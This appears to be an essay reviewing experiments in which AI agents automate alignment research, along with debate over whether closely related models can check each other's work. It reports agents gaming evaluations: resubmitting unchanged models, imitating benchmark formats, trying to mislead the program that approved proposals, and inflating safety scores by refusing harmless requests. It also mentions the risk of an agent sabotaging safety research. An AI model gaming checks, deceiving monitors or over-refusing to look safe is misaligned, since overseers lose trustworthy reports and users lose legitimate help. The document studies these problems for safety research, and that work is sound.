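Agents working on the same failure usually proposed the same kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

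Giving the agents different starting points didn't keep their proposals varied. In one experiment on jailbreaks, each of five agents began with a different human idea. Chen and colleagues measured variety by how evenly the proposals were spread over eight families of methods. Early on, the proposals were as varied as if the agents were using 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 when all five began with the same idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and both groups ended with the equivalent of about 1.3 families.

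Identical weights could explain this, but the agents also read the same survey and saw each other's results. Published research may be the main influence. Like the agents' winning method, the best human idea for reducing deception centered on training the model to repeat its neutral answers under pressure.

The agents may agree because they have converged on what works. On sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when agents couldn't see each other's results, though this again compares single runs. But if the favoured method has a weakness that the benchmarks miss, most of the alternatives on the leaderboard will have it too.

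### Cheating and shared judges

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

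The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude models did the monitoring, and nobody measured how often they miss cheating by another Claude model. If they miss half of it, the true rate is nearly 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also both the auditor and the judge in the Petri audits of the ten fixes. The public benchmarks are a more independent check because other researchers designed them, though language models score some of them too.

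An agent can also exploit a weakness in a score without breaking any rules. In a separate week-long experiment, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues had added a check for excessive refusals because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. They would have no such check for a shortcut they hadn't foreseen.

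### A Claude model trains a stronger one

In the experiment closest to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

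In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The 65% is impressive for so little data, but the audit that measured it also guided the search. Sonnet 5 kept whatever scored best, so the result partly reflects how well it learned to satisfy that audit. The 65% is also the highest of more than 50 noisy scores. The main experiment gives stronger evidence of a real improvement, because its small models had to pass benchmarks that the agents hadn't worked on.

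Inheritance is also a more serious possibility here, because the same company built the researcher and the model it trained. If both overlook the same kind of bad behaviour, Sonnet 5 won't write examples that correct it, and an audit by a third Claude model might not reveal it. Chen and colleagues could test for this by having people and models from other companies design a new audit, then comparing the two versions of Opus 4.8 on it. They acknowledge that their results cover only ten failures and may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extended training on other tasks.

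### Whether related models can correct each other

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the overall plan is going well. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Automated audits are the best measure of alignment he knows of, though he calls them very imperfect, and by that measure Anthropic's models improved a lot during 2025. Simple fixes often worked. For example, after Anthropic added some training data and prompts to discourage harmful behaviour by agents, the measured rate of such behaviour fell to about zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

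His central argument is that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People can understand such a model's work because it works at their level and in their field. If people could eventually have solved the rest of the problem, the model can too.

Leike admits that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work. He doesn't think this has to stop the plan, since researchers can measure progress in many areas. Where a model lacks good judgment about what to study, it could try many ideas, and people or other models could filter the results. It could also replicate the most interesting findings many times.

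A commenter on the essay objects that closely related models can't provide the independent criticism that makes human science reliable. Human research groups make different mistakes and find faults in each other's work. If one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research, subtle errors could spread through the whole field. The commenter adds that these errors would be hard to isolate because even routine work involves judgment, such as deciding what to plot or which results to mention.

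A good objection to relying on replication is that the same model could repeat a mistaken assumption every time. But human groups aren't fully independent either. Physicists, for example, once shared a mistaken belief in the aether.

Leike agrees that correlated errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. They could notice shared errors and correct them by changing the agents' instructions. He also thinks most small judgments don't matter much. How well human evaluation works depends on what people look at. According to Leike's essay, Claude already writes almost all of the team's research code and reads most of the records of model behaviour. People who see only the findings could miss an error in how Claude selected or described the evidence.

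### Starting with the research that people can check

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research into three kinds to help decide which work to give to agents first. The first kind aims to improve a number, such as the rate of reward hacking. The second is ordinary science, in which experiments can support or refute an idea. The third is conceptual research, in which people can only judge an idea by thinking and arguing about it, at least until after they have to act on it. Carlsmith thinks people have judged the first two kinds well and conceptual research poorly.

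The experiments by Chen and colleagues mostly fall into the first group. They chose their task partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgment, to tell whether a fix worked. Writing a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to decide what a set of results implies about a model that hasn't been deployed yet. So the success of those experiments doesn't refute the warning from Bowkis and colleagues.

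Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on methods such as debate, or study how models that do well on easy problems behave on harder ones. He argues that this isn't circular because building an AI that can do conceptual research may not require much conceptual research, just as building an AI that can do physics may not require much physics.

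He also recommends evaluating how an agent works as well as what it produces. A detective may believe a detailed alibi because the suspect seems unable to invent one so consistent, but the same alibi would be weak evidence from someone who could. Likewise, a convincing safety report is better evidence if researchers have good reason to think that the agent that wrote it was trying to be accurate. Carlsmith separately discusses the danger that an agent might sabotage safety research on purpose, which Bowkis and colleagues leave out of their argument.

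A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that experimental progress can close the gap. Companies can ultimately use objective measures such as revenue to tell whether AI has become more capable, but they can assess alignment only through human judgment, which may be wrong. Carlsmith shares some of this concern. If an agent's mistake ruins an attempt to build a more capable model, the developers can try again, but they may not get another chance after a mistake in a safety assessment.

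Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both suggest testing oversight methods on questions whose answers only the experimenters know. For example, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people who missed the mistakes to find them. They could also ask non-experts to use agents to reproduce scientific results that are too recent for the agents to have learned. These tests would show whether AI can help people find errors that experts already recognise, but not whether it can find errors that the experts share, because the experts supply the answers.
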